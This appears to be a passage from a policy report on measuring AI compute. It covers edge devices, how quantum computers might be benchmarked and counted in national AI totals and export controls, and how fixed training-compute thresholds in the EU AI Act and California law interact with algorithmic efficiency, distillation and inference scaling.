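In a 2021 note, Strier predicted that 80% of AI compute would move to the edge, but gave no source and did not specify whether the 80% referred to the devices' peak speed or to the work they would do.

Measured by peak speed, the forecast is less far-fetched than it sounds. Data centres had about 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, so an 80% share for the edge would have required 64 million there. If a modern phone performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 50 phones match the peak speed of one H100, and reaching 64 million H100-equivalents would have taken 3.2 billion phones. Counting laptops, games consoles and cars would reduce that number considerably.

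The forecast almost certainly failed if judged by work done. Developers train the largest models in data centres, and most devices cannot run them. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, and the leading models are probably much larger. Phones also do no AI work for most of the day, whereas data-centre operators have a strong financial reason to keep their chips busy. An exact answer would require usage data from billions of devices.

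## Quantum computing: what can be counted and when it should be

There is no fixed rate for converting a quantum computer's operations into FLOP. Quantum computers have not yet beaten ordinary ones at a practical AI task, so leaving them out of national AI totals makes little difference today. But governments are spending heavily on them. The OECD reports that 18 of its member countries and the European Union had adopted quantum strategies by November 2025, and cites an estimate that governments worldwide have committed $55.7 billion since 2013.

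### Qubits, gates and errors

A bit in an ordinary, or "classical", computer is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes. Describing n qubits together takes 2^n amplitudes, about a thousand for 10 qubits and 10^21 for 70. But measuring the qubits yields only one bit from each, and the amplitudes determine how likely each result is. A useful quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do that for only some problems.

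A gate is an operation on one or a few qubits, and a circuit is a sequence of gates. For example, the CNOT gate flips one qubit if another is 1. CNOT is one of the Clifford gates, and a classical computer can easily simulate a circuit made only of these. To go beyond classical computers, a quantum computer also needs non-Clifford gates, such as the T gate.

Heat, vibration and imprecise control all cause errors, which add up quickly. If each gate fails once in 1,000 uses, a circuit of 1,000 gates runs without a failure about 37% of the time, and a circuit of 10,000 gates about once in 22,000 attempts.

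Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit across several physical qubits, the hardware units. Repeated checks reveal errors without disturbing the stored information. A code's "distance" determines how many errors it can detect and correct. A distance-2 code can detect a single error but can't locate it, so the operator has to discard the run. A distance-3 code can correct one error. Larger distances take more physical qubits, and they help only if the hardware's error rate is below a threshold. Google's Willow chip got below that threshold in 2024 with a distance-7 code, according to Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker*.

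### Why a gate has no fixed value in FLOP

One way to convert would be to calculate how much ordinary arithmetic a quantum computer can do. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) does this for a hypothetical future machine with 10,000 logical qubits and gates that take 10 microseconds. A 16-bit multiplication would need 200 sequential steps, or 2 milliseconds, and the machine would have room for 21 multipliers, so it would perform about 10,500 multiplications per second. The paper's figure for one NVIDIA A100, a GPU released in 2020, is 195 trillion per second. On this basis, the hypothetical machine would be about 19 billion times slower than one A100, even though it is far better than any existing quantum computer.

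Officials could instead count the operations a classical computer would need to simulate each gate. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes an experiment by IBM and the University of Chicago that ran 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates on 70 logical qubits. Simulating 70 qubits by brute force means updating about 10^21 amplitudes for every gate. Even at one operation per amplitude, the two-qubit gates alone would take nearly 3 × 10^24 operations. A 15-minute run that trained no AI model would therefore count as more than a quarter of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for AI models.

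The second method gives answers that are unstable as well as strange. If the T gates were removed, a classical computer could simulate the circuit with a few hundred simple operations per gate. A CNOT gate would therefore count as either 10^21 operations or a few hundred, depending on the other gates in the circuit. The count would also drop whenever someone found a more efficient way to simulate quantum circuits.

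Buyers care about how much time a quantum computer saves, which depends on the problem. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers needs exponentially fewer steps than any known classical method. Grover's algorithm, which searches an unsorted set of possibilities, takes roughly the square root of the number of steps a classical search needs. For many other tasks, researchers know of no quantum speedup.

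### What the usual measures record and miss

Companies advertise their machines with different numbers, which Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Benchmarks*, warns buyers not to treat as comparable.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | Size of the hardware | Errors, speed and connections between qubits |
| Two-qubit error rate | How often a basic gate fails | Number of qubits, speed and the cost of linking distant qubits |
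| Quantum volume | Largest square circuit that passes a test | Speed and performance on long circuits |
| Circuit layers per second | Speed | Whether the results are correct |
| Logical qubits | Number of encoded qubits | Strength of the protection and number of discarded runs |
| Reliable operations | Length of calculation the machine can complete | Speed, unless reported separately |

Physical qubits are the easiest to count, but the count depends on which components are included. IBM says its Nighthawk r2 processor has 120 programmable qubits. It also lists 218 couplers and 120 reset elements, which it considers almost indistinguishable from qubits in engineering terms, for a total of 458 "physical quantum elements". The number of qubits can also fall as machines improve. IBM's Condor had 1,121 in 2023, over nine times as many as Nighthawk r2. D-Wave's Advantage2 has more than 4,400, but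 it is an annealer, which looks for low-energy solutions to a particular type of problem and cannot run arbitrary circuits.

Error rates are comparable only if they describe the same operation. Quantinuum, which makes trapped-ion quantum computers, has reported an error rate of about 0.08% for two-qubit gates on the physical qubits of its Helios machine. Rojas gives a "record-low failure rate" of 0.0005% for Helios, but that figure comes from work on fault-tolerant computing. Listing it as a physical error rate would make the machine's error rate look over 150 times lower.

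Quantum volume combines a machine's size and quality. A tester runs random circuits with equal numbers of qubits and layers of gates, and finds the largest number, n, at which the results pass a statistical test. The quantum volume is 2^n, so a machine that passes at 25 scores about 33.6 million and one that passes at 26 scores twice that. To check the results, the tester has to simulate the circuits on a classical computer, which becomes impossible at about the point where a quantum computer might be useful. Useful calculations also need far more layers of gates than qubits. The best current methods for breaking RSA-2048, a common encryption standard, need about 1,400 logical qubits but hundreds of millions of gates.

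IBM introduced circuit layer operations per second (CLOPS) to measure speed. It now also reports whole circuits per second, with 100,000 for Nighthawk r2 and about 4,000 for its older Heron processors. Most of that increase comes from resetting the qubits faster between runs, so it helps with jobs that repeat a short circuit many times but does little for a single long calculation.

Logical qubits are hard to compare because companies apply the term to very different levels of protection against errors. Rojas calls the 70 logical qubits in the IBM and Chicago experiment "error corrected", but the research paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), describes codes that detect errors and a procedure for discarding the affected runs. The team used only 76 physical qubits in total. Discarding runs cut the effective error rate tenfold, and the final fidelity, a measure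 of how closely the output matches the intended one, was at least 0.349 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is impressive for such a large circuit, but a long calculation can't rely on discarding every run with an error, because almost none would be left.

*Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the company Infleqtion encoded 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms with a distance-2 code. Microsoft and the start-up Qolab have proposed four conditions for a "scalable" logical qubit. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) tests ten studies against these conditions and compares the conditions with the rules of a $215 million contest run by the US Energy Department. Until officials agree on such conditions, an inventory that lists logical qubits should also give the code's distance and the share of runs discarded.

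### Counting reliable operations

The most useful measure for policy is probably the number of operations a quantum computer can perform before errors spoil the result. Researchers often count these in "quops", where one quop is one logical qubit operating for one clock cycle. However, a cycle can accomplish much more on one design than on another.

Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, introduced a standard test called QUOPS. It uses random circuits made of CNOT gates and single-qubit rotations:

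1. The size of a circuit, s, is the number of rotations plus twice the number of CNOT gates.
2. A machine passes at a given size if the circuits keep at least 61% of their "polarization", which is 1 for a perfect run and 0 for pure noise.
3. The score is the largest size passed, as long as s is between w² and w³, where w is the number of qubits used. This excludes circuits that are too narrow or too short to be hard for a classical computer.

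If each counted operation has an error rate of ε, polarization falls roughly as e^(−εs), where s is the number of counted operations. It reaches 61% when s = 1/(2ε), so halving the error rate doubles the score. Testers run each circuit forwards and then in reverse, and check how often the qubits return to their starting state, so they don't have to simulate the circuits classically.

| Machine | Qubits in the machine | QUOPS score | Qubits used | QUOPS per second |
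|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 6 | 20,000,000 |
| IBM ibm_boston | 156 | 204 | 6 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56 | 1,320 | 12 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1 | 98 | 1,504 | 16 | 303 |
| Helios-1 with error correction | 98 | 40 | 4 | 4.9 |

Helios could complete a circuit seven times as large as Willow could, but Willow was 66,000 times as fast. The difference in size is partly because Helios can bring any two ions together, while Willow's qubits interact only with their neighbours, so a gate between distant qubits takes several extra steps. Many of the researchers work for Quantinuum, whose machines scored highest, but the same test was run on Google and IBM hardware, and the software is open-source.

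The last row shows why counting logical qubits alone is risky. With a distance-3 code, Helios scored 40, compared with 1,504 without error correction. The researchers chose a simple code and say that better ones exist. For now, though, error correction adds operations that introduce more errors than the code removes.

A machine's score also depends on how many repetitions its operator will accept. Error mitigation, which averages thousands of noisy runs, could in principle let Helios handle a circuit of 20,442 operations, but at only 0.29 operations per second. IBM reports accurate results from Nighthawk r2 on circuits with more than 7,500 gates. That figure comes from a different test, so it doesn't mean Nighthawk is five times as capable as Helios.

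QUOPS scores can't be added across machines. Ten Helios machines can run ten circuits of 1,504 operations at once, but they can't run one circuit of 15,040 operations. Their speeds can be added, because the machines can split the repetitions of a single circuit among them. A national inventory could therefore report the best score in the country and the total speed of all machines that reach a given score.

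### How far away useful machines are

Proctor and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take a score of about 250 million. Calculating the energy of FeMoco, a molecule involved in turning nitrogen into fertiliser, would take about 340 million. Both are roughly five orders of magnitude above Helios's score. Speed is much less of a problem, since breaking RSA-2048 in five days would take about 5,700 operations per second. *Quantum Advantage in Resource Estimation* (2025) adds that nobody yet knows whether machines that can perform a million reliable operations will be useful.

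Quantinuum's scores have doubled about every 1.4 years and IBM's every 2.1 years. At those rates, the machines would reach the required scores between 2050 and 2070. Company roadmaps are much more optimistic:

- Gibson (2026), in *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality*, reports that IBM's next processor, Nighthawk r3, is to run 10,000 operations across 520 qubits. IBM (2026) plans to pass 1,000 qubits in 2027 by linking two of them.
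- In 2025 IBM announced a machine called Starling for 2029, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates.
- Google has a goal of one million physical qubits but has not set a date.
- China's Tuoyuan is aiming for 100 logical qubits, also without a date.

Quantum Brief counts 50 milestones from 21 companies. The companies have delivered 27, missed the date for two and not yet reached the other 21. This record is better than the field's reputation might suggest, but many of the delivered milestones were qubit counts or single experiments, and companies can choose targets they expect to meet. Fault tolerance could make progress much faster than the past trend, because physical qubits alone are unlikely to get much beyond 10,000 operations. Proctor and colleagues project that 20 to 30 well-protected logical qubits, made from 1,000 to 5,000 physical qubits, could pass that level.

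### Break-even for a quadratic speed-up

Many proposed uses of quantum computers in AI rely on quadratic speed-ups, where a problem that takes a classical computer M² steps takes a quantum computer only M. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, compare the running times:

quantum time = M × t_Q

classical time = M² × t_C

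The quantum computer is faster when M is greater than t_Q ÷ t_C, where t_Q and t_C are the times for one quantum step and one classical step.

Suppose a quantum step takes 1 millisecond and a classical step takes 10^-11 seconds, long enough for an H200 to perform about 10,000 operations on 16-bit numbers. The quantum step takes 10^8 times as long, so the quantum computer is faster only on problems that need more than 10^16 classical steps. At that size, both machines take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

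A day-long calculation might be acceptable if the alternative were a single classical chip, but AI developers rarely use only one. Search and similar tasks are easy to divide, so 1,000 classical processors finish them about 1,000 times as fast as one. The next table gives the quantum computer's break-even time, using the same step times.

| Speed-up | 1 classical processor | 1,000 processors | 100,000 processors |
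|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quadratic | 28 hours | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| Cubic | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Quartic | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 22 seconds |

Faster gates would help more than buying more quantum computers. Splitting a quantum search among 100 machines makes it only ten times as fast, whereas the break-even time for a quadratic speed-up is proportional to the square of t_Q. If a quantum step took a tenth of a millisecond, the 28 hours would shrink to 17 minutes, though the 317 years would still be about three years.

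Babbush and colleagues analyzed a similar case, assuming an optimistic 17 milliseconds per quantum step and 33 nanoseconds per classical step. The quantum computer would break even after 2.4 hours against one processor core and after about a year against 3,000 processors. Comparing it with 3,000 processors is realistic because an error-corrected quantum computer would probably need thousands of classical processors just to interpret its error checks.

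Later estimates mostly agree that a quadratic speed-up is unlikely to be enough. Hoefler and colleagues found that it could let a quantum computer overtake a classical one within about two weeks only if each step involved at most 68 yes-or-no operations, too few for any serious problem. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) considers a quantum computer that is 10^13 times slower per step than a classical one, which would be faster overall only on problems that take more than 10^26 classical steps. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reviews several other studies and finds that the overhead of error correction usually cancels out a quadratic speed-up.

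### Loading data and reading the answer

AI training uses enormous amounts of data, which quantum computers load slowly. Hoefler and colleagues estimate an input speed of 1 Gbit/s for their hypothetical quantum computer, compared with 10,000 Gbit/s for a GPU. At those rates, loading the 140 GB of parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 19 minutes on the quantum computer and a tenth of a second on the GPU. They conclude that quantum computers suit large calculations on small amounts of data.

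Many proposed algorithms avoid this overhead in theory by assuming quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored items at once. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) notes that the classical processors needed to run such a memory could often solve the problem themselves.

Reading out the answer also takes a lot of computation. A quantum computer may hold a trained model's parameters as amplitudes, but each measurement gives only a little information about them. Reading all the parameters therefore requires repeating the calculation at least as many times as there are parameters, which cancels an exponential speed-up.

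Some promised gains have disappeared because classical algorithms improved. A quantum algorithm for recommending products, published in 2016, seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. Two years later, Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that came close to its speed by sampling the data in a similar way, and others extended the idea to more machine-learning problems. The same has happened with hardware demonstrations. In 2019, Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a task its quantum chip finished in 200 seconds. By 2022, Chinese researchers had done the task in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs.

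### Evidence on AI workloads

The strongest recent evidence for quantum AI concerns memory. Zhao and colleagues proved that a small quantum computer can classify large datasets, or reduce them to a few important variables, with exponentially less memory than a classical computer needs. Their method adjusts the qubits slightly with each piece of data and then discards the data, so it needs no QRAM. The result holds even if the classical computer has unlimited time, and it doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

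In simulations, quantum computers sorted film reviews into positive and negative ones and analysed gene activity in cells. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, they matched classical methods that stored 10,000 to a million times as many floating-point numbers. But a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at 32 bits each, which fits easily on a phone. The memory saving would become valuable with much larger datasets. The quantum computer would probably take longer, though, because it still has to process the data one item at a time. The tasks are also much simpler than training a language model.

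Evidence on the speed of training is much less encouraging. An earlier proposal turned the training process into a large set of linear equations, which a quantum computer can in theory solve exponentially faster. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) added up the full runtime, including loading data and reading out the result. The quantum method was faster only for models with more than 10^20 parameters (100 million times as many as a trillion-parameter model) and calculations longer than 10^19 seconds (over 20 times the age of the universe).

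Wolf and colleagues based their calculations on an older equation solver because nobody had published a detailed hardware estimate for the better solver in the original proposal. A newer solver could lower the break-even point considerably, but the remaining gap is so large that training with this method looks unrealistic for the foreseeable future.

Other researchers insert small quantum circuits into existing AI models. *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested this on a model with almost 900 million parameters that processes images and text. Accuracy ranged from about 51% to 79%, depending on which part of the model the circuit replaced. Training took between 3.2 and 7.8 hours, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model. However, the quantum versions stopped training after two rounds without improvement and the ordinary one after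 five, so the shorter times do not show that quantum circuits speed up training.

*Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (2026) reports the energy use, rather than the speed, of a quantum circuit attached to the end of a language model and run on a trapped-ion machine. If quantum computers eventually save memory or energy without saving time, a measure based on operations per second will not capture the benefit.

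General claims of "quantum advantage" are weak evidence that quantum computers are useful for AI. *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026) reports that IBM considers the milestone met in 2026 and now aims to show an effect on industry by 2028. The IBM and Chicago experiment produced random samples that are hard to generate on classical computers, which makes it a useful test of hardware. Chemistry and materials science are more likely early applications, and quantum computers might help AI indirectly there by producing accurate data on molecules for training ordinary models.

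### Quantum computers in official instruments

The OECD's advice on quantum technologies is separate from its work on AI compute. Business at OECD, which represents companies, calls the OECD Recommendation on Quantum Technologies the first international standard with shared principles for the responsible development and trusted use of these technologies. The principles don't give statisticians a unit of measurement, but the OECD has recognised the need for one. The Quantum Insider's *Governments Face Key Challenges in Quantum Technology Policy, OECD Report Finds* (2025) reports that experts stressed the importance of robust benchmarking.

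US export controls already set a numerical limit on quantum computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it in September 2024 to match controls in several partner countries, without waiting for agreement in the usual multilateral group. Base's *ECCN 4A906* shows that the limit combines the number of working physical qubits with the error rate of the CNOT gate. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is controlled if its error rate is 0.01% or less. The threshold is 0.1% for 100 to 199 qubits and rises in steps to 0.6% for 1,100 to 1,999. Machines with 2,000 or more qubits are controlled whatever their error rate. The entry does not cover annealers such as D-Wave's.

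Using both qubit count and error rate avoids the worst problem with counting qubits alone, which is that a large but unreliable machine may be less useful than a small, accurate one. But the steps produce odd results. Helios has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08%, so it appears to fall outside this control, although it had the highest score in the QUOPS test. With two more qubits and the same error rate, it would be covered. IBM's planned 520-qubit processor would be covered with an error rate of up to 0.4%, five times that of Helios. The entry also leaves out speed, connections between qubits and the quality of error correction. Officials may still prefer it because they can check both numbers without running a complicated test.

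The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, also buys quantum computers and connects them to existing supercomputing centres. It describes the supercomputers in petaFLOP/s and the quantum computers in qubits, so Europe already counts quantum capacity separately, though in a very basic way. For example, a machine in Poznań, Poland, has 20 qubits, and one in Ostrava, Czechia, has 24.

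Quantum computers have no accepted equivalent of Linpack. The engineering association IEEE has a project on performance metrics, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a common vocabulary in 2024. The US defence research agency DARPA runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which instead examines whether a company's design could lead by 2033 to a machine whose results are worth more than the cost of running it. This assessment is closer to what planners want to know, but it takes years of expert review.

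### The gap in AI laws

The compute thresholds in AI laws are not worded to cover quantum operations. The EU's AI Act counts floating-point operations, while California's law on frontier AI and the revoked US executive order refer to "integer or floating-point operations". A quantum gate is neither kind of operation. If a developer trained a model partly on a quantum computer, the legal total would include operations on the classical processors that correct its errors but leave out those on the quantum processor.

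Adding "or quantum operations" to the text would not help. Willow performs about 20 million QUOPS per second, or 1.7 × 10^14 in 100 days. If each counted as one FLOP, the EU threshold would be nearly 60 billion times the run's total. Counting the classical work needed to imitate each gate would instead inflate the total and could bring a short physics experiment close to the threshold. Because quantum computers can't yet train competitive AI models, legislators have time to find a better solution.

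### Three ways to include quantum computers

A government could convert quantum and classical computing into **one combined unit**, but the total would depend almost entirely on the tasks used to compare them. A combined unit would give ministers a single total and prevent companies from avoiding a rule by moving work to a different type of machine. The best version would probably measure how many H100-hours a quantum computer replaces on a fixed set of tasks. However, a future machine could replace an enormous number of H100-hours at factoring and none at training a language model. The total would also change whenever someone improved a classical algorithm, even if no country had bought or built anything. TPP can combine number formats because speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, but no similar pattern links quantum gates to FLOP.

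**A separate quantum account** avoids having to convert quantum capacity into units of classical compute. For each machine, officials could record the number of qubits, the QUOPS score and speed, the type of error correction and the share of discarded runs. They could collect this information now and replace the benchmark later without disturbing the series on classical AI compute. The account would also help with policy on encryption and chemistry, where quantum computers are likely to matter sooner. But readers might assume that a country with impressive quantum figures has more AI capacity. Regulators would also need another way to decide when a quantum computer should count towards an AI threshold.

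The remaining option is to **count quantum computers as AI compute only once they outperform classical ones on a named AI task**. This keeps speculative machines out of AI totals and gives companies a clear test. The government would have to specify the dataset, the required accuracy and a budget for each type of computer. It would also have to count the time spent loading data, reading results and correcting errors, and let outsiders propose better classical methods. Without these conditions, a company could pass the test by comparing its quantum computer with a weak classical method.

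Officials may name the wrong task. If they chose training speed, they would miss a machine that saved memory, as in Zhao and colleagues' proposal. Naming several tasks that cover time, memory and energy would reduce this risk. Officials might also learn of an advance late if a company kept its results private, and reporting requirements for large quantum computers would make that less likely.

The last two designs work well together. A separate account is easy to keep while there are so few machines, and it would give officials the data to notice when a quantum computer was approaching the level needed for a named task. A machine that passes the test should then count toward AI capacity for that task only. A combined unit would make sense only if quantum computers performed a wide range of AI work with a fairly steady advantage, and nothing published by late 2026 suggests that this is close.

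## Fixed compute thresholds in AI law

Better algorithms are a more immediate problem for AI laws than quantum computers are. A law that applies only to models trained with more than a set number of operations can miss newer models that reach the same ability with fewer, even if chips do not improve.

### What a threshold stands for

Legislators use training compute as an early, easily estimated sign that a model may be capable enough to need scrutiny. Language models have generally become more capable as developers used more compute to train them, and a developer can estimate the total before a run begins. Tests measure a model's capabilities more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of their peak 16-bit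 speed, 10,000 H100s would finish in about a month. Few companies had that much hardware in 2023, when the EU settled on 10^25 FLOP as its threshold, so most developers did not have to deal with the regulator.

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, with duties since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| US executive order on AI (2023) | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
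| US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 | Government announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| Federal bill drafted by Anthropic | 10^25 | Leaked draft, under revision |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties, but can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law targets. California instead includes a compute threshold in its definition of a frontier model. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

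Safety advocates and the investor David Sacks objected to the Anthropic draft for different reasons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the advocates thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Sacks objected to the threshold of 10^25, which he expected to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

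The cost of training gives his worry some basis. The month-long run on 10,000 H100s takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up can raise that much, although it would also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

### What developers have to count

The EU total covers more than the final training run. The Act's preamble includes all computing meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another AI model). The Commission's guidelines accept two ways of estimating the total:

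training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which adds about two operations per parameter per token. A training run that totals 8 × 10^24 FLOP without this repeated work would total nearly 1.1 × 10^25 with it. The first total is below the EU threshold and the second is above it, so the law has to specify whether repeated work counts.

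Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, examined the Commission's draft guidelines and recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They argue that some of the exclusions, such as those for repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a project, would let developers leave out a substantial part of their work. They would count all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, including multiplications by zero if the hardware carries them out.

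Their biggest concern is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student 10^24. Counting only the student's training would put it at a tenth of the EU threshold, while including the teacher's would put it at about twice the threshold. The Commission's draft included teacher models in the count, but the Forum's recommendations did not. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that helped to teach it.

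The proposal would exempt two kinds of computing from the count. Developers could leave out the computing behind free, openly available models and data, since anyone can start from those. Regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so, to stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then excluding the computing used to train it. Developers could also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting it would penalise caution. They would have to justify this second exemption in an itemised report, since much safety work also makes a model more useful.

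A separate EU rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to improve a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and stay just under the threshold. The rule makes sense if capability rises in step with compute, but less sense if a short period of additional training can greatly increase it.

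### How better algorithms lower the compute needed

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computing, for instance by choosing better training data or changing a model's design. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If it falls by a factor r each year, the amount needed after t years is:

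compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

The table applies this to a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Even at the slowest rate, after three years 1,000 H100s could do in 11 days what had taken 10,000 of them a month. At the fastest rate, a single H100 could do it in about 32 hours, which seems unlikely. The highest estimates probably describe a short period or a particular way of measuring capability. But the uncertainty makes it hard to schedule revisions. To keep covering models of the same capability, a regulator would have to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations after about two years at the slowest rate and after less than seven months at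 the fastest.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a much stricter use of thresholds, in which governments would ban training above a set level. A threshold set too high would permit the models it was meant to prevent, and lowering it would require governments to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if an ordinary consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

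In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used considerably less compute than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, but had recommended 10^25 since June.

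A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for efficiency. But McCandlish acknowledged that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation harder to dismiss as self-serving.

Governments had to raise the old export limits on computers because ordinary machines became faster. With training compute thresholds, bigger budgets push more models above the threshold, while better algorithms allow capable models to stay below it. Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload, but more of the capable models would then fall below it.

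### Capability added after training

Longer inference, which a training count leaves out, can make up for a smaller training run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on studies in which a tenfold increase in inference often helped as much as a 3-fold to 10-fold increase in pre-training. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × extra powers of ten of inference

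A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The compute counted by law would still be a tenth of the EU threshold.

The extra inference can easily exceed the training compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer. If it uses ten thousand times as much, each answer takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, and half a million such answers take as much computing as the 10^24 FLOP training run.

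Ord's formula has limits. Extra inference helps most with problems that take people a long time or have answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many methods also reach a point after which more compute adds little, but that point has been moving. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

A training threshold identifies potentially dangerous models. If the legal total also included inference, coverage would depend on how each customer used a model, so the same model could fall under the law for one customer but not for another. Ord considers a two-part rule that would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower level, such as 10^24, if developers had trained them to benefit from long periods of inference. That would include many reasoning models, but officials would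 have to decide what kind of additional training qualifies.

The problem is smaller when developers use inference to improve the next model. They may run a reasoning model for a long time, select its best answers and train a new model on them. The EU counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data toward the new model's total, but a law that counted only the final training run would not.

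Ord considered whether pre-training runs might stop growing, at a time when reports suggested that larger runs were bringing only modest gains. The runs kept growing, and in Our World in Data's December 2026 account of Epoch AI's database, the highest estimate of training compute was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Regulators therefore have to deal with growth in both training and inference.

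### How many models exceed the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by 2028. They used Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 and followed these steps:

1. Project the total computing used for AI. They chose growth of about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast and a 6.3-fold historical trend.
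2. Assign part of it to training models for release, 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the next two years.
3. Choose the size of the largest run, usually between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.
4. Divide the training compute by model size. In past years, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.
5. Draw models at random from each size range until they use up its share, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

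The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% prediction interval in parentheses.

| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

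A particular law would not cover every model in the table. Some developers will release models only in China, and the EU may not treat image generators as general-purpose models. But the medians are probably too low because Epoch's database covers only notable models. Modified versions could also add to the number of models covered.

Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every count they checked from 2020 to 2023. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is a fairly weak test because the method's data came from the same years.

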